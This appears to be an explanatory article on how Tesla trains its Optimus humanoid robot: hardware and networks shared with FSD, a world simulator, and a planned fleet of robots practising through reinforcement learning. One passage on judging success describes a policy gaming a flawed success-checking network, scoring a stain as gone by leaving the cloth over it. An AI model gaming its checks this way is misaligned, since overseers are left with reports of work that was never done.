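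Tesla hasn't said why it kept the suits or brought them back. One possible reason is that a suit measures a joint's position even when no camera can see it. If a collector wears both a suit and cameras, engineers can use the suit's measurements to check and improve the software that estimates joint positions from video. A fairly small number of people in suits could then make a much larger amount of video recorded without suits more useful.

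## What the robot shares with Tesla's cars, and the plan for robots to practise

Tesla presents Full Self-Driving (FSD), its software for driving cars from camera images, as a head start for Optimus. Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that "it's very much the same AI" in the car and the robot.

Sharing technology could mean that Optimus and Tesla's cars have the same chips and training computers, code and network design, trained weights (the parameters θ that training produces), or data. Tesla has claimed that they share chips and a design. It hasn't clearly claimed that they share weights, and Musk admits that the robot has nothing like the cars' supply of data.

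### Chips and training computers

Musk told Patel that the robot would use the same Tesla AI chips as the car. Reports differ on which chip. According to Dolphin Research's *TSLA (2Q26 Trans)* (2026), a broker's notes on the July earnings call, Tesla expected to make its AI5 chip in volume in 2027 and to put its successor into Optimus first, from around the middle of the year. Lambert reports from the October call that AI5 itself should go into Optimus around April 2027. Tesla may have changed its plan, or the notes, which aren't verbatim, may be wrong about which chip was meant.

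Using the same chip in the car and the robot saves design work and lets engineers reuse the software that runs networks on it, but it doesn't show that the networks have anything in common. Sharing a training computer doesn't show this either. Fortune (2025) credits Cortex, a computing cluster at Tesla's factory in Austin, with advances in FSD. A cluster like this can train any kind of network, so Tesla could use it for Optimus even if the robot's software had nothing to do with the car's.

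### One network from camera to controls

Tesla's claim that the robot and its cars share a network design dates from AI Day 2022, when the company said the robot was using the car's 3D perception network. This network divides the space around the cameras into small blocks and estimates which of them contain something solid. Whether a block is full doesn't depend on the machine carrying the cameras, so the design suits a robot almost as well as a car. Tesla still had to collect new training data, because footage from its cars doesn't show the inside of offices.

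Perception is only the first of three stages in an older self-driving system. One network finds the lanes and vehicles, hand-written code chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering. An end-to-end network replaces all three stages, turning camera images directly into control commands. Tesla applied the term to Optimus in September 2023, when it released a video of the robot sorting coloured blocks. A person moved the blocks during the task and the robot adjusted, which it couldn't have done by replaying a stored sequence of movements. But the video showed only one simple task at one table.

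Musk gave Patel some figures for how the car's network operates. It takes in about 1.5 gigabytes of video a second, at 36 frames a second, and sends out about 2 kilobytes of commands a second, in 18 updates. Each update therefore draws on

1.5 GB ÷ 18 ≈ 83 MB

of new video and produces about 110 bytes. The early layers turn each image into a smaller set of numbers that describe surfaces and objects. Later layers combine the cameras and the last few moments, so that the network can tell a walking pedestrian from a standing one. The final layers reduce all this to steering and acceleration.

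Imitation learning adjusts all of these layers together, including the ones that process the images, until the commands resemble a human driver's. Engineers don't have to program the network to use road signs and ignore the leaves on a tree, an example Musk gives, because training preserves whatever information helps it match the driver. But when the car makes a mistake, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian, it is hard to tell whether the network failed to detect the person or detected them and produced the wrong command.

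Elluswamy told investors in July 2026 that Optimus follows "the same end-to-end strategy that drives FSD", according to the transcript in StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. He also said that the same team works on both, which fits with his taking over Optimus in June 2025. But Lambert reports that in October, Musk said Tesla was still working through problems with the robot's AI architecture (how its networks are laid out and connected), which suggests that the car's design did not carry over unchanged.

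Optimus also needs to plan its tasks, which the car can largely do without. A car's owner gives FSD an exact destination by typing in an address, but a robot told to "tidy the kitchen" has to decide what belongs where and what to do first. Musk told Patel that Grok, the large AI model of his company SpaceX, would organise groups of robots and assign them tasks, so Optimus may end up with a planning model above the network that moves its joints.

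### The world simulator

In October 2025 Elluswamy described how Tesla combines the end-to-end network with a world simulator, and said that the approach extends to Optimus. A world simulator is a network that generates the video a car's or robot's cameras would record after a given action. Engineers need one because recorded video doesn't change with a new policy's actions. If the driver in the recording braked and the new policy steers left instead, the video still shows the car braking.

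The simulator and the policy run in a loop:

a_t = π(x_t)

x_{t+1} = W(x_t, a_t)

Here x_t stands for the recent camera images, π is the policy, a_t is the command it returns, and W is the simulator, which generates the next images from the current ones and the command. The new images then go back into the policy. Engineers can use the simulator to rerun a near miss with new software or to add a cyclist who wasn't there. The policy can also practise there without endangering anyone. Engineers can train W on recordings in which the commands are known, because the next frame of the recording is the correct output.

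Musk told Patel that Tesla had made a "physics-accurate reality generator" for the cars and had since done the same for the robots. He wanted millions of simulated robots to practise in it while tens of thousands of real ones narrowed the gap between simulation and reality. If a simulated hand lifts a wet glass nine times out of ten but a real one drops it half the time, engineers can use the real attempts to correct the simulator until its results match the real ones.

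Such errors are likely to be most common where the robot touches things. A driving simulator mostly has to get shapes and motion right, but whether a glass slips from the robot's hand depends on friction and finger pressure, which video doesn't record. A video generator can therefore produce a convincing clip of a grip that would fail in reality.

### Trained weights

On the July call, Elluswamy made a much stronger claim about the cars than about the robot. He said that "the same v15 models" that run the Model Y would also work on the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. He also spoke of the team that had produced the "v15 software that now works on Optimus as well", which could mean that either the software or the team now works on the robot. Dolphin Research took him to mean the team, which makes more sense because a network that outputs steering and acceleration can't move an arm.

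Tesla could still reuse some of the weights. Engineers often copy the image-processing layers of one network into another and train new layers for the new outputs. A network that has learned to judge distances in traffic might then need fewer training images of kitchens. Elluswamy didn't say whether Tesla does this.

According to Dolphin Research's notes, Tesla fitted some Cybercabs with steering wheels and pedals to collect driving data for the new chassis. If even a new car chassis requires new data, Optimus will need far more, because it has legs and hands instead of wheels.

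### A fleet of cars and a "fleet of humans"

Tesla owners produce almost ideal training data when they drive, in effect doing the work of teleoperators without pay. The car can record its camera footage together with the driver's steering and braking, so each observation is labelled with an action taken on the type of machine that Tesla wants to train.

Patel told Musk that Tesla can't do the same with Optimus, because nobody can use robots that don't work yet. Musk agreed that this was an important limitation. He said Tesla would soon have 10 million cars on the road, and that it was "hard to duplicate that massive training flywheel".

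The robot also has far more to control. A car's movements are controlled by two numbers, steering and acceleration. If each had only ten settings, there would be 10² = 100 possible commands at any moment. A robot with, say, 40 joints would have 10⁴⁰. The real problem is much smaller because the joints move together when the robot reaches or steps, but the policy still has to learn from data which combinations are useful.

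Mistakes are harder to avoid for Optimus than for a car, because the robot has to touch things to do its job and a car should touch only the road. A car can also often slow down and stop when its software is unsure, but Optimus may fall over if it stops moving halfway through a step.

In July, Elluswamy answered an investor's question about training data by saying that Tesla has "a broad fleet of humans" giving it data, just as it has a fleet of cars for FSD. Factory workers do many different jobs, so the comparison holds for variety, but footage of people lacks the action labels that come with driving data. He also said that the data came from "all of the workers at our factory", which is hard to reconcile with reports that Tesla moved most of its recording away from active production lines after workers objected.

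By July, Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and, by Elluswamy's account, without a notable incident. He called their record "a huge validation of Tesla's entire AI approach". It is evidence that cameras and a learned network can drive a car when data is plentiful, but the first fully unsupervised robotaxis came only around the end of 2025, after Tesla had spent years collecting data from customers' cars. Optimus has to learn harder tasks with much less data from its own body.

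### The Optimus Academy

Tesla's solution is to build a fleet of robots for practice. In the February interview, Musk said this "Optimus Academy" would have at least 10,000 robots and perhaps as many as 30,000, as Tesla North's *Elon Musk* (2026) reported. On the earnings call of 21 October, he put the number at 10,000 to 20,000. According to Stanciuc, Elluswamy said the robots would first learn by watching people and then improve through what Tesla calls self-play. Musk expected to solve the remaining problems with the AI, the hardware and its reliability around the end of 2027, when deliveries to outside customers should begin.

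Take a robot that practises wiping a table. It attempts the task while a computer records it as in teleoperation, but without an operator. Something then judges whether the table is clean. Training makes the commands from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely, which Elluswamy called a reinforcement learning loop. One basic version adjusts the policy so as to

maximise Σ (R − b) log π_θ(a | o)

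where π_θ(a | o) is the probability that the policy chooses command a after observation o. R is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, and b is the average success rate. If the robot succeeds 20% of the time, commands from a success get a weight of 0.8 and commands from a failure get −0.2. If it never succeeds, every weight is zero and it learns nothing. This is why the robots need to watch people first: imitation has to produce a few successes before practice can build on them.

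Practice also captures the robot's own mistakes, along with any recoveries. With teleoperation, operators have to record recoveries on purpose.

The hard part is deciding what counts as success. A simple sensor can check whether an electrical connector completes a circuit. To judge whether a robot has cleaned a table, Tesla could pay people to watch or train another network to compare images from before and after. Such a network makes mistakes, and the robot's policy can learn to exploit them. If the network only checks whether a stain is visible, leaving the cloth on top of the stain scores as well as wiping it up. A person or another robot also has to dirty the table again after each success. In his July answer, Elluswamy didn't address how to judge success or reset the task.

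In machine learning, "self-play" usually means that a program plays a game such as chess or Go against copies of itself. The rules determine who won, the opponent improves along with the player, and computers can run millions of games quickly. Musk uses the word more in the sense of a child playing with objects. When a robot practises cleaning a table, there is no opponent that improves with it, and no fixed rules define when the table is clean. The success of self-play in board games is therefore weak evidence that the Academy will work.

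The amount of data could still be very large. If 10,000 robots practised for ten hours a day, an assumed figure, they would produce

10,000 × 10 = 100,000 robot-hours a day,

as many hours as a team of 100 people with cameras might film in a year. But an hour of robot practice isn't equivalent to an hour of human video. It is better in one way, because it contains the robot's own commands and shows what happens when the robot's own hand grips something. It is worse in another, because the people in the videos already know how to do the job.

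Suppose each attempt takes a minute, including 20 seconds of wiping and the reset, and 5% of attempts succeed. The 10,000 robots would make six million attempts a day, and the 300,000 successes would include only about 1,700 hours of wiping. The failures are useful too, but thousands of them may be nearly identical, especially if the robots all practise in the same few rooms. People filming at work or at home would record a wider range of places and objects.

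Practice also wears out the robots. Lambert reports that one of the problems Musk listed in October was keeping Optimus from wearing out after a month of use. Ten thousand robots with fragile hands would need a lot of repairs.

### What Tesla's robots were doing in 2026

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relays a September report by The Information that Optimus production had risen from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Tesla kept most of these robots for testing, training and data collection, so it may already be doing some of the Academy's work on a smaller scale.

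At 300 robots a week, Tesla would need about 33 weeks to build 10,000. Managers reportedly wanted a line that could build more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026, which would cut this to less than ten weeks. At the eventual target of about 20,000 a week, one week's production would fill the Academy, but Owens reports that Musk expected to need "a year, maybe longer" to reach full production. The robots Tesla was building in September were not the version it plans to sell, so some of their practice data may not suit the final version's hands.

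According to The Information, the robots in Tesla's factories worked only in tightly controlled, supervised areas and ran programs for specific tasks. It is unclear whether engineers had written out the movements or trained a separate policy for each task, but in either case the robots could not take on a new job on request. Musk also said in July that no humanoid robot could yet do "generalized tasks", though he predicted that Optimus would be the first.

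In October Musk promised that a video of Optimus doing tasks nobody had pre-programmed would come out within a month or two. In November he promised a realistic demonstration of the robot in everyday interactions within two months, according to 科创板日报's *特斯拉人形机器人或迎新进展！马斯克：两个月内放出交互视频* (2026). This moved the deadline from late December to mid-January 2027. The video does not appear to have come out by early December.

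함 (2026), in *머스크, 게임하는 AI '그록티머스' 라이브 공개…테슬라·스페이스X AI 통합 가속*, describes Musk's live demonstration of "Groktimus", software that plays computer games by combining Tesla's vision technology with Grok. It closely resembles "Digital Optimus", a project Musk had described in July, in which a Tesla computer processes a screen as live video and operates it, while a larger model sets the tasks. Musk said the physical robot would need the same ability to use touchscreens.

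함 treats the demonstration as a display of general control technology for Optimus, but also reports calls for outside verification. If the software works as Musk described, Tesla has adapted its approach to driving for a different kind of machine. Practice is easy in this setting because a game keeps score and restarts by itself, and the robot can't drop objects that exist only on a screen.
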